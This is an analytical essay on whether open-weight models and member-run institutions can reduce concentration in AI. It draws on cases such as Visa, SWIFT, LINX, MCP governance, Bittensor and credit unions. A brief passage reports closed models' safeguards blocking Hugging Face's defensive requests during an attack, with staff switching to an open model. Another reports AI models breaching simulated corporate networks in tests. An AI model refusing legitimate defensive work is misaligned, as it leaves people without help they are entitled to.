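A model is of little use to people who cannot run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips. At the price Public AI planned to pay for its servers in Zurich, those chips would cost about $110,000 a month, which is the dues of 11,000 members paying $10 a month each. Mozilla found that the best open model for a single server scored 52.6 and the best for a single chip scored 40, on a scale where the best model scored about 63. Members who want to run a model at home therefore face a much longer lag than the headline figures imply. It may be as much as a year, according to an older estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

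Most cooperatives will rent compute rather than own it, in a market where five companies own 71% of the supply. The remaining 29% leaves room for independent hosts, but they also depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

China is building a partial alternative to Nvidia's chips. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, trained its open-weight GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips, which shows that a developer can build a strong model without Nvidia. But this does not make the chip market competitive, since a cooperative that switched from Nvidia to Huawei would still depend on a large company.

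However, chipmakers and leading developers have different interests. Nvidia profits when more customers can run AI, which is one reason it publishes models and publicly defends open ones. A cooperative can use Nvidia's chips to compete with OpenAI as long as Nvidia gains nothing by refusing. The cooperative would be in a far weaker position if chips became so scarce that suppliers reserved them for their largest customers, or if one company owned both the best model and the chips.

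### Whether open models disperse power

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known case against relying on openness in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that a published model can be easier to inspect, reuse and adapt. But a company that wants to compete with the model's publisher still needs computing power, data, skilled labour and a way to reach customers, and publishing the parameters doesn't provide these. They add that openness can strengthen the publisher. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models that became an industry standard, so outsiders' improvements fit easily into Meta's own systems. A company can also present itself as open to escape regulation. Garrido-Merchán calls this openwashing and lists it among the main threats to an AI commons.

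Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend a narrower benefit in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). When anyone can run and modify a model, many organisations can decide what it will do, instead of the developer alone, and more of them can compete to build products. They concede that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing and chips.

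The two papers are largely compatible because they discuss different layers of the industry. RedMonk describes an incident that supports Kapoor and colleagues. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to use closed models to respond, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then used Zhipu's open model, GLM, to defend the company. Open parameters gave Hugging Face an option that no closed developer had been willing to offer, regardless of who made the chips.

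Revenue figures support Widder, West and Whittaker's argument. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, but closed developers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. The periods differ and the open share has grown since, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that open models can spread widely while closed developers keep most of the revenue, and with it the ability to pay for the next model. Meta's retreat from Llama also supports their argument, because the company always had the power to stop publishing its models.

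### Where good enough is enough

The Decentralization Research Center argues that alternatives do not need to match the frontier. In its map of the field, *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen draw on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated but that working alternatives exist everywhere else.

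Much of this evidence comes from people who build or study the alternatives, and the builders wrote three of the case studies. Such evidence can show that a system works, but a system that works for a few hundred contented users may do nothing to restrain a company with hundreds of millions.

The claim still holds for many ordinary uses. Someone who wants a private explanation of a lease or a medical letter needs a correct answer, and it makes no difference to them whether someone else's model can also design a protein. If a task's difficulty stays the same, the lag between closed and open models only delays when open models can do it. RedMonk uses the closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for being good enough and judges that open models reached it between April and July 2026.

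Open models can also restrain prices for such tasks. Mozilla estimates that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla credits much of the fall to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which forced other suppliers to respond. Better chips and more efficient software must also have contributed, and Mozilla is not neutral. But the mechanism is plausible, because suppliers can't charge much when many competitors offer the same work at a low price.

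This restraint weakens near the frontier. Suppose an engineering firm gives a closed model 100 jobs a month, and an open model could do 80 of them equally well. If the closed model's developer doubles its prices, the firm can move those 80 jobs but must pay double for the other 20. Interconnects observes that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, leaving open ones in "perpetual catch-up". Next year's open model may handle those 20 jobs, but by then the firm will have found harder ones. Many large companies already divide their work this way. Mozilla found that 73% of them had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, so at least 30% use both.

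### Where relative strength decides

A lag does more harm when the other side has the better model. In the experiments on unequal agents, a weaker agent bargained a worse price for its user. The stakes are higher in computer security, where a defender who is slightly too weak may lose everything.

AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and had three OpenAI models try to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier, failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting position than intended. Still, models released a few months apart had opposite results, and open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by at least that long.

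Other tests show a smaller gap between restricted and open-weight models. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. The difference was larger in the more complicated attack, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. But the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3 per attempt, while the OpenAI model cost $17 to $46.

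A weak model can partly make up for its weakness if it is cheap enough to run many times. If a strong model has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw in one $20 attempt, and a weak one has a 30% chance in one $2.50 attempt, eight attempts with the weak model cost the same as one with the strong model. Together they have a 94% chance of finding the flaw, provided each attempt is independent. A cooperative could therefore protect its members well by repeatedly searching their systems with a cheap model. More attempts don't help with flaws the weak model can never find. On AISI's network, extra runs with GPT-5.6 Sol might have produced only more failures.

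The best defensive models are also the ones developers share most selectively. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. According to a study summary quoted by Mediafax, those firms then disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies without access. The advantage was about 40% when the comparison was with 26 large companies outside China. Even a 40% advantage would matter to a hospital or water company that was not given access. Developers have a good reason to limit access, since it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. But during that time the developers decide who is well defended, and a cooperative of small organisations has to ask them for access.

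### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could use prices to measure how far open models restrain the leading developers. They could track what closed developers charge for a particular kind of work before and after an open model can do it, and compare this with prices for work that no open model can do yet. If both fell about equally, cheaper computing would be the likelier cause. If prices fell mainly for the work an open model can do, open models would be the cause, and their influence would be mostly limited to that work. Researchers would also need to check whether prices rose again after a supplier such as Alibaba withdrew.

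A different test, of independence, would be for a public or member-owned laboratory to use about as much computing as Apertus did and try to match the best open-weight models without company-made parameters or answers from closed models. If its model were only a few months behind, a halt in Chinese releases would set shared services back but not end their supply of models. If it were far behind, shared services would depend on companies' willingness to release models, however well their members governed them.

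For security, AISI could repeat its attack with defenders present, some using the best open model with a large budget and others using a closed one. Developers would also have to let an outside body publish the scores of their private models, after a delay if necessary. Without those scores, a cooperative can measure how far it is behind the products companies sell, but not how far it is behind their private models.

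## Who ends up controlling shared infrastructure

Having plenty of good open models would not help people much if a few members, or an outsider, took over (or "captured") the institution meant to serve them. Members who stay in control can also do harm by shutting out newcomers or overcharging everyone else. Banks, newspapers, stock exchanges and internet companies have run shared institutions for decades, and their experience gives some idea of when each problem arises.

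### Why members need to want the same things

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) explains who owns a firm by comparing the costs of buying from it with the costs of owning it. Customers who own a firm are less exposed to high prices and worsening terms, as supporters of platform cooperatives argue, but they have to supervise its managers and agree with one another.

Hansmann argues that how hard it is to reach agreement often decides who ends up in control. Farmers' marketing cooperatives would be safer selling several crops, but they typically handle only one because growers of the same crop want nearly the same things. Some leading American law firms used to divide their profits strictly by age. This removed any financial reward for working harder, but it apparently prevented quarrels about who deserved more.

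The habit of treating owners equally makes it hard to discipline them. Owners of hardware shops have often jointly owned the company behind their brand, but this is rare in fast food. Hansmann suggests this is probably because a fast-food chain must be ready to expel a badly run restaurant, and co-owners find it hard to expel each other. An AI cooperative could have the same difficulty disciplining a member who used its models for fraud.

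Member ownership also helps when buyers cannot judge what they are getting. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers could not tell what was in a bag of fertiliser, and investor-owned sellers took advantage, so farmers set up their own suppliers. Investor-owned firms became dominant again only once buyers could check quality, which federal disclosure rules helped them do. AI users have a similar problem because they cannot easily tell whether a company keeps their conversations or quietly switches to a cheaper model.

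### A cooperative or an outside owner

In *The Governance of Exchanges*, Hart and Moore (1996) compared a members' cooperative with a firm owned by an outsider. An outside owner with little competition charges too much. A cooperative with one vote per member tends to do what its median member wants (the one in the middle when members are ranked by how much they favour a proposal), even if a minority would gain far more from a different decision.

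Suppose five firms want to use a data centre that costs $10 a month for each firm it serves. The service is worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a month to them. A cooperative would charge each firm $10 and serve all five. An outside owner without competitors would make the most profit by charging $60, so two firms would go without a service that is worth more to them than it costs to provide.

The data centre could also add a faster server for $50 a month. The server is worth $40 to each of the two largest users and $4 to each of the other three, or $92 in total. If the cooperative splits the cost equally, each of the five firms pays $10, and the three smaller ones vote against it. The outside owner would buy the server, because the two largest users would pay $40 each to use it. The table compares each arrangement with the best possible result.

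| Situation | Monthly value lost under a cooperative | Monthly value lost under an outside owner |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor | $42 | $52 |
| A competitor sells the basic service for $20 | $42 | $12 |
| No competitor, but the server is worth $18 to every firm | $0 | $76 |

Competition limits what the outside owner can charge but doesn't correct the cooperative's bad vote. When the firms value the server equally, they all vote for it, and the cooperative does much better. This matches the general result in Hart and Moore's *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (1998) that a cooperative becomes less efficient relative to outside ownership as competition increases and as its members' interests become more skewed. They also show that members who rank the options in the same order will unanimously choose the best one, while an outside owner typically caters to the customer closest to leaving.

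This result weakens the case for cooperatives that sell inference. Suppliers have the least power over them when many companies can run the same open-weight model, but that competition also keeps an outside owner from overcharging much. Members then gain more from knowing how the service treats their data than from lower prices. They would benefit more from owning a bottleneck, such as the only directory of personal agents.

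In *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, Pirrong (1999) objects that Hart and Moore's voting model leaves out deals between members. The two largest users could pay $25 each for the server and still come out $15 ahead, at no cost to anyone else. Cooperatives can avoid many bad votes this way if their members accept that some will pay more and get more.

### Members who shut the door

Pirrong's evidence from financial exchanges points to a worse problem than bad votes, which is that members who own shared infrastructure can restrict entry and fix prices. For most of their history, these exchanges were owned by the traders who used them. The New York Stock Exchange had not changed its number of members since 1929, and when Chicago's futures exchanges admitted more people, they gave them limited trading rights. Members of nearly all exchanges also fixed the commissions they charged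 the public, until governments stopped them. At the two large Chicago exchanges, the memberships were often worth more than five times the exchange's assets, which suggests that much of their value came from keeping others out.

Most of these exchanges were nonprofits, but they could still make their members rich by restricting competition among them. Pirrong argues that the most efficient traders preferred nonprofit exchanges because a profit-making exchange would have split its profits equally between them and less efficient members. Nonprofit status is therefore weak evidence that an AI consortium serves the public.

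Members can close a cooperative even when none of them dominates it, as the Associated Press did. In the early 1940s it had more than 1,200 member newspapers, which shared their reporting and could not pass it to outsiders. Its board could easily admit a paper that competed with no member. An applicant that competed locally with a member who objected needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a payment, which could exceed $1 million in New York. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld an order against these rules. The association could still choose its members, but members could no longer use the rules to keep out their competitors.

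A new paper in Chicago did not harm a member in Boston, and its dues would have helped pay for the service. The Boston member still had a reason to support the rule that kept the new paper out, because it wanted the same protection from new papers in Boston. Shared interests make a cooperative easier to run, as Hansmann argues, but they also make it easier for members to agree to exclude others.

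### From the banks' Visa to the investors' Visa

Bank of America created the card that became Visa and licensed it to other banks. Hansmann writes that these banks became reluctant to rely on a competitor that could change their terms. He says this limited the card's growth and led Bank of America to sell the system to them. Each member bank's votes broadly reflected how much card business it did.

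Visa's member banks welcomed almost any other bank, because each one brought more cardholders and shops. They were much less welcoming to rival card networks. Visa refused to let a bank owned by Sears join because Sears also owned the Discover card, and an appeals court allowed the refusal in 1994. Visa also barred its member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The Justice Department sued over this rule in 1998, and the courts struck it down. The shops that paid the card fees never had a vote in how Visa was run.

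Visa and Mastercard both belonged to their member banks until they sold shares to the public, Mastercard in 2006 and Visa in 2008. Hansmann attributes Mastercard's change to the threat of antitrust action over the many banks that owned both networks. In 2024 the Justice Department sued Visa again, alleging that it had illegally protected a monopoly in debit card payments. Visa had already excluded rivals when its member banks owned it, so its exclusion of rivals didn't begin with investor ownership. But the sale did end the banks' direct control, and shops could no longer be given a vote simply by widening the membership.

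Stock exchanges took the same path. *Marketplace Platforms or Exchanges?* describes how the major exchanges changed from member cooperatives to listed companies over about fifty years. Hansmann thinks new trading technology weakened the exchanges' market power, so brokers no longer needed to own the exchanges to protect themselves from it.

### SWIFT and the power of states

SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, has remained a cooperative since 1973. It is based in Belgium and connects more than 11,000 institutions. Members hold shares according to how much they use the network, and the number of directors a country can nominate depends on its members' combined shares.

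In 2012 the European Union banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. It reconnected most of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement, restored its own sanctions and pressed SWIFT to comply. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, even though the European Union opposed the American policy. In 2022 the European Union ordered SWIFT to cut off seven Russian banks, and it later added more.

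Many people think some or all of these sanctions were justified, but members' votes did not decide whether SWIFT enforced them. SWIFT had to obey European law, and its leaders and member banks also had reason to fear American penalties. A cooperative that carried most of the world's AI agent traffic would be just as attractive to governments. Better internal voting rules would not protect it from this pressure, but a second network under a different legal system might.

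### An exchange that stayed open

The London Internet Exchange (LINX) began in 1994, when five internet providers connected their networks at a shared switch to swap traffic directly instead of paying other carriers to deliver it. Its members own it, and each has one vote regardless of size. At first only traditional internet providers could join, but the members voted to relax this rule around 2000. LINX now has hundreds of members, including large content companies.

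LINX had good reasons to stay open to new members. Five networks can form ten direct connections, and a sixth adds five more, one for each existing member. A newcomer's fees also help pay for the equipment, which can usually take another connection at little extra cost. Some newcomers compete with existing members for customers, but keeping them out would achieve little because they could connect privately, pay a carrier or join another exchange.

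The exchange also avoids many arguments because it does very little. It runs the switches, and each network decides which others to swap traffic with. A small broadcaster and a giant telephone company can therefore share it without agreeing on much else, which is another way of meeting Hansmann's condition.

| | Owners | Votes | Turning point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Newspapers | A majority of members could reject a local rival | Supreme Court ruling, 1945 | Still a cooperative, without the power to block rivals |
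| Visa | Banks until 2008, then investors | Weighted by card business under the banks | Sale of shares, 2008 | Antitrust defendant under both kinds of owner |
| SWIFT | Banks and other financial firms | Shares follow use, and directors follow each country's shares | European ban on serving certain Iranian banks, 2012 | Still a cooperative, but states can make it cut off banks |
| LINX | Connected networks | One per member | Vote to admit other kinds of network, around 2000 | Still member-owned and open |

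These cases suggest that members admit newcomers when they expect to gain more than they lose. A cooperative that buys inference should therefore stay open, since more members mean more bargaining power and lower overheads for each. A group that shares scarce chips has more reason to close, because every new member lengthens the queue. A data cooperative could be open or closed. More patients make a health database more valuable, but photographers who license their pictures for AI training may prefer to keep other photographers out.

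### Who votes on the agent protocols

AI already has a large industry consortium. In December 2025 the nonprofit Linux Foundation (2025) set up the Agentic AI Foundation to hold three open projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data; OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents; and Block's agent software, goose. Anthropic's gift of MCP resembles Bank of America's sale of Visa, since competitors are more likely to adopt a standard that no rival owns.

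| Membership | Annual price for existing Linux Foundation members | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each, with a limit of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to compete in elections for shared representation on the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | The right to nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote or board seat |

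The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page lists these terms and marks the Platinum level as unavailable. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight Platinum places at the start. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, reports that each also has one representative on the committee that reviews new projects. Nalley works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the board. A manager from Shopify joined the board in January 2026 to represent the Gold members.

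The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members by October. Its public announcements name at least 29 Gold members, including Visa, which joined in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). At the listed prices, those 29 would pay $5.8 million a year and the eight Platinum members $2.8 million, but the Platinum members would still have a majority on the board unless the other members gained at least eight seats.

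The board decides on budgets, recruitment and new projects, but each project keeps control of its technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*. Two Lead Maintainers have final authority over MCP. They can veto any decision by the other maintainers and appoint or remove members of the senior group below them. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, which also need the approval of two thirds of the senior group and of a Linux Foundation company. MCP reserves no maintainer roles for companies, so a maintainer who changes employer keeps the role. Both current Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. One of them was appointed in April 2026, when an Amazon engineer joined the senior group (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

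MCP's governance is far from one member, one vote, but it is less closed than the Associated Press was. Anyone may use, copy and change MCP under its Apache licence without joining the foundation. Discussions that lead to decisions must be recorded where all the maintainers can see them. Under this arrangement, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic released a joint extension to MCP in January 2026 that lets tools display charts and forms inside conversations in both ChatGPT and Claude.

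The arrangement would create a conflict of interest if a change to MCP helped most of its users but cost Anthropic money. For example, the senior maintainers might want to make it much easier for people to move their tools and records from Claude to another assistant. Two Anthropic employees could veto the change, and critics would have to trust those employees to be impartial or start a rival version. A rival version would need support in the most popular assistants and programming tools, many of which belong to Platinum members, so the right to copy the protocol protects Microsoft better than it protects a small company.

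### Votes that people can buy

Token-governed networks promise broader control, since anyone can buy a token. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured who held power in Bittensor, the network that Templar used to pay its contributors. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each a separate market for some kind of AI work. Validators like Templar's score the work, and a validator's scores count for more if its operator has staked (locked up) more tokens in the network. Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, examined about 122,000 wallets in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025.

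In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together command a majority. For the people doing the AI tasks, rewards were also more strongly correlated with stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with quality scores (0.1 to 0.3).

In one respect, these figures overstate how concentrated control was. The median subnet scored 886 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, about what eleven equal holders would produce and below the 1,150 that Akimitsu found for the use of frontier models. A subnet with 2,000 wallets may have a dozen large holders and many tiny ones, so the top 1% can own nearly everything without any one person being in charge. But the figures count wallets, and one person can own several, or one wallet can hold stakes delegated by many people. Bittensor also changed how it values subnets the day after the data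 end, so the current figures may be quite different.

Control over upgrades may have mattered more than control of the stake. Templar's dispute with Bittensor in 2026 was about a group of three people who approved the network's upgrades.

Larger studies of token-governed bodies outside AI find that few holders vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 such bodies with large treasuries. In 36 of them, holders must register their tokens before voting, and in 32 of those, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. At Compound, a lending service, holders had registered only 19% of all tokens, so a bloc with just under 10% of all tokens could outvote everyone else. An earlier study that Pahari and colleagues cite found that three voters were enough, on average, to decide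 a vote there.

According to research cited in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), turnout in token-governed bodies averages about 6%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations. But *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that about 64% of voting power took part in bodies on the Internet Computer network. That figure probably overstates how many people study the proposals, because it excludes tokens that aren't locked up to vote and holders can set their votes to follow someone else's automatically. Delegation raises turnout partly by giving a few delegates more power.

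Member cooperatives can have this problem too. Chalmers observes in the Cosmos Institute essay that the people who attend participatory meetings are mostly activists, academics and professionals, not a fair sample of those affected. Even when every member has an equal vote, the few who read every proposal can end up controlling the cooperative.

### Rules that make capture harder

The Associated Press case supports publishing the conditions for admission and giving applicants' competitors no special say over who joins. Open admission also needs a safeguard against takeovers. If a cooperative had 60 members and its cheapest membership cost $5 a month, like the Inference Cooperative's, someone could enrol 61 friends for $305 and outvote everyone else. A six-month wait before new members can vote on the charter would make this slower and more visible without keeping anyone from using the service.

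Limits on votes have to apply to people or organisations, not to accounts. Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above a cap set at the 88th percentile of wallets, and calculate that this would increase the number of wallets needed to seize a typical subnet. But a large holder could divide the same tokens among many wallets unless the network checked who owned each wallet. Identity checks would solve this but reduce privacy. Pahari and colleagues suggest changing registration, locking and delegation so that they disenfranchise fewer legitimate holders.

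Equal votes can still fail a minority with much more at stake, as in the example of the faster server. A cooperative could let groups of members pay for their own additions, and require major decisions to pass both by a majority of members and by a majority weighted by use. Weighted votes alone would have left Visa's largest banks in charge. Neither rule would have helped shops, which were outsiders, so a service whose decisions affect many outsiders should also reserve seats for them.

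Limits on sale matter most when a cooperative becomes valuable. If 1,000 members own a service that an investor would buy for $20 million, each member can collect $20,000 by selling, while people who need the service later pay higher prices. A charter can remove this temptation by requiring that the proceeds of a sale go to another cooperative or a charity. This rule also makes it harder to raise money, because investors want to be able to sell too.

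Members who leave need usable copies of their records and, for a protocol or a model, an open licence that gives them the right to copy it. Garrido-Merchán notes that a system's design can enforce rules as firmly as a licence does, so it also matters who holds the passwords. At MCP, the Lead Maintainers are administrators of all the project's infrastructure. For a network like SWIFT, a copy of the software is almost useless, since a bank that leaves can no longer reach those that stay. Such networks need working links to a competitor before a crisis begins.

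### Records that could answer the question

Visa, SWIFT and the Associated Press are famous because they became powerful, so they are a poor sample of member-run institutions. Researchers could instead follow a group of such institutions for twenty years from founding, including those that failed. They would record whether newcomers competed with existing members, who could vote and who could sell. If the institutions that stopped admitting members were mostly those where newcomers took customers or scarce capacity from existing members, admission rules would deserve most of the attention. If institutions were just as likely to stop admitting members where newcomers helped everyone, the voting rules or the managers would be more likely causes.

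*Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) examines whether a heavier workload leaves fewer people in control of token networks by comparing the number of proposals, the breadth of participation and the concentration of votes in each body, quarter by quarter. Applying this method to Bittensor after its 2025 change, with wallets grouped by owner, would show whether power there has spread.

The Agentic AI Foundation could resolve much of the doubt about who controls it by publishing how each board member votes and every use of the Lead Maintainers' veto. The most informative cases would be proposals that Gold and Silver members favoured but that would cost the Platinum companies money. If several of these passed, that would suggest the companies' guaranteed seats matter less than they appear to. If none reached a vote, researchers would need to check whether members had stopped proposing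 them.

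## Whether shared institutions have reduced concentration

A member-run institution can stay open to newcomers and treat its members fairly for decades without weakening any large company. To find out whether it has, researchers must examine how many customers its rivals keep, what they charge and whether they stay in the market. Economists have done this for banks and farm produce, and the history of payments and email offers some evidence about software.

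### What to measure

Suppose four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the shares, is 3,000. If a new cooperative then wins 10% of the market, how far the index falls depends on which firms lose customers to the cooperative.

| Source of the cooperative's 10% | Other firms' new shares | Index, including the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
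| A tenth of each firm's customers | 36, 27, 18 and 9 | 2,530 |
| The largest firm only | 30, 30, 20 and 10 | 2,400 |
| The smallest firm only | 40, 30 and 20 | 3,000 |

In the last case, the cooperative has only replaced the weakest private firm. The index can even rise at another layer of the industry. If the cooperative wins a tenth of each firm's customers but rents all its computers from the largest firm, that firm's machines do 46% of the work. The index is 3,250 when shares are measured by who owns the machines.

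Prices and the index don't always move together. If the four firms match the cooperative's lower price as soon as it opens, few customers will switch, so the index will barely change even though everyone pays less. If the cooperative instead charges the usual price and attracts people who like its values, the index would fall to 2,530 but nobody would pay less. A good study therefore looks at both market shares and what private firms offer people who never join the cooperative, which is where the yardstick effect should appear.

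### Why simple comparisons mislead

People have the strongest reason to start a cooperative where private firms treat them badly. Suppose the only bank in a town pays savers 1%. The residents open a credit union, a bank that its depositors own, and the old bank raises its rate to 1.5%. Another town has five competing banks that pay 2% and no credit union. A comparison of the two towns will show that banks pay half a percentage point less where there is a credit union, even though the credit union led the old bank to raise its rate by half a point.

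Kumse (2020), in *Evaluating the Economic Impacts of Agricultural Policy Interventions*, notes that farmers' cooperatives may compete hardest where local institutions are good and farmers are skilled. Those farmers might get good prices even without a cooperative, so comparing regions can overstate what cooperatives achieve. The effect of credit unions can be understated, because savers leave less money in them when banks pay well, as Hannan (2002) points out in *The Impact of Credit Unions on the Rates Offered for Retail Deposits*.

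Emmons and Schmid, in *Bank competition and concentration*, found that credit union membership and bank concentration affected each other in American counties between 1989 and 1996. By Hannan's account, people in counties where a few banks dominated were more likely to join a workplace credit union, and a rise in membership led to higher bank concentration a year later. *When For‐Profits and Not‐For‐Profits Compete* reports that membership and bank concentration were correlated from 1990 to 2000, but not in 2001 and 2002.

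Emmons and Schmid's second finding, which seems unfavorable to credit unions, may come from leaving them out of the index. If five banks each have a fifth of a county's customers, the index is 2,000. If one bank closes and a credit union takes over all its customers, each of the other four banks has a quarter of the remaining bank customers. The index for banks then rises to 2,500, although savers still have five institutions to choose from.

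To get around these problems, researchers look for an event that strengthened cooperatives in some places for reasons unrelated to local prices.

### Credit unions and bank rates

The best such event is a 2017 rule change that let federally chartered credit unions in the United States accept more kinds of members and serve larger areas. *Credit Union Expansions* (Chen, Ramcharan and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2014 to 2019 to compare counties where these credit unions were already common with counties where they were rare. The federal regulator applied the rule nationwide, so it did not single out counties where banks were overcharging.

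The table shows how much more bank rates changed after 2017 where federal credit unions' share of lenders was 10 percentage points higher. Changes are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and large banks are those with at least $100 billion in assets.

| Product | Small banks | Large banks |
|---|---|---|
| One-year savings certificate | +4.3 | +0.8 (weak evidence) |
| Three-year savings certificate | +3.9 | No clear change |
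| Credit line secured on a home | −23.6 | No clear change |
| 15-year mortgage | −13.5 (weak evidence) | No clear change |

On a $10,000 one-year certificate at a small bank, 4.3 basis points is worth $4.30 a year. Chen and colleagues also give a figure of 21.7 basis points, but for a county where the credit unions' share rises from zero to half. This figure is for credit unions in their text but for small banks in their results table. The effects on loans look more valuable but are based on far fewer observations.

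Large banks mostly withdrew from counties where credit unions grew, closing branches and cutting back on mortgages, and they shifted towards standardised loans that need little local knowledge. Small banks stayed and competed, but more of their loans went bad. Low-income borrowers gained, since federal credit unions approved about 1.5 percentage points more of their home-purchase loan applications, relative to those of the richest borrowers. *The Effects of Competition in Consumer Credit Market* (Gissler, Ramcharan and Yu, 2019), which examined an earlier natural experiment, also found that responses varied by type of lender. Finance companies lent to riskier borrowers, while banks relied more on close relationships with customers.

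The finding that large banks kept their rates the same is less certain than it looks. Hannan cites several studies showing that big banks tend to offer one deposit rate across many cities. Chen and colleagues compared each bank's branches with its other branches in the same quarter, so their method would have shown no effect if a large bank had raised its rate everywhere because of credit unions. The same problem would arise with an AI developer that charges the same prices worldwide. A cooperative might be too small to change those prices, and if it did change them, there would be no unaffected customers for comparison.

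Counties with many credit unions may also have differed from other counties in ways that began to matter around 2017, and the study's check for earlier trends covers only the three quarters before the rule. Credit unions are exempt from federal income tax, so the results combine the effects of member ownership and a tax subsidy.

Hannan's older study has a weaker design but covers about 80 large cities. It compared the rates that some 240 banks and savings institutions paid on three kinds of account in 1998, using three measures of credit unions' presence. All nine estimates linked a greater presence to higher rates, but four were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The largest implied that a typical difference in membership between cities added 11 basis points to bank rates, when the average money market account paid 2.68%. In a 1984 paper on 412 Pennsylvania banks in 1971, Hannan found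 that credit unions had no detectable effect on savings rates or opening hours, perhaps because they were still tiny in most of the state.

### Farm cooperatives and private buyers

Farmers form cooperatives to sell their produce, so a yardstick effect would raise the prices that private buyers pay. *The Cooperative Yardstick Revisited* (Hanisch, Rommel and Müller) compared milk prices across the European Union from 2000 to 2010. Cooperatives' share of dairy processing ranged from about 10% in Romania to nearly 100% in Sweden, and farmers generally received higher prices where that share was higher. The paper estimates that cooperatives accounted for €1.66, or 6.7%, of an assumed German price of €25 per 100 kilograms.

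That figure comes from the most cautious of six estimates, which is also one of the least precise. The effect in Germany could be anything from a loss of about €2.80 to a gain of about €6.10, given the usual margin of error. Three simpler calculations gave clearly positive results, but they treat repeated observations of one country as independent. Hanisch and colleagues had cooperative market shares only for 2010, so they could not test whether prices rose when cooperatives grew. They accept that a country's laws or culture might explain both strong cooperatives and high prices.

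Kumse studied individual Thai jasmine rice farmers who sold to private buyers. In Sisaket province, a large marketing cooperative had its own mill and dryer and competed with private mills for rice. In Buriram, a province with similar incomes and farms, farmers' organisations had half as much milling capacity and no dryers, and invited private buyers to use their collection centres. Kumse surveyed 360 households in 36 villages and estimated that private buyers paid 10.9% more in areas with direct competition.

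The cooperative bought about 11,000 tons in the 2018/19 season, little more than 1% of the roughly 909,000 tons the province produced in 2017. A buyer that small hardly changes the provincial index. If the effect is real, it shows how much a small rival can do near its own mill, where farmers can easily take their rice to it instead. The contrast between the provinces also suggests that a cooperative must be able to do the work itself, and that providing a place where private companies do business may not be enough.

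Kumse used the language that families speak at home to deal with the selection problem. Most villages in the Sisaket study area speak Lao Isan, while most in the Buriram one speak Northern Khmer. The difference goes back 300 years and should not affect the price of rice today. But 93% of the sampled farmers in Sisaket spoke Lao Isan and none of those in Buriram did. Language therefore indicates little more than which province a farmer lives in, and anything else that differed between the provinces in 2018 could explain the result. It is reassuring that prices in the two provinces were almost equal between 1999 and 2004, but that was long before the survey. Cheap government loans also helped the cooperative buy rice.

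Rice Today's *The spillover effect of direct competition between marketing cooperatives and private intermediaries*, a summary of the published study, warns that results may differ for other crops and countries. It also calls free-riding a serious challenge. If private mills match the cooperative's price, farmers can get that price without joining, and the cooperative may lose the members it needs to keep pressure on the mills' prices.

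### Community-owned broadband

Local utilities offer another comparison. In 2018 David Talbot and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared the prices of community-owned fibre networks in the United States with those of private internet providers. The community-owned network was cheapest over four years in 23 of the 27 communities where they could match basic broadband plans.

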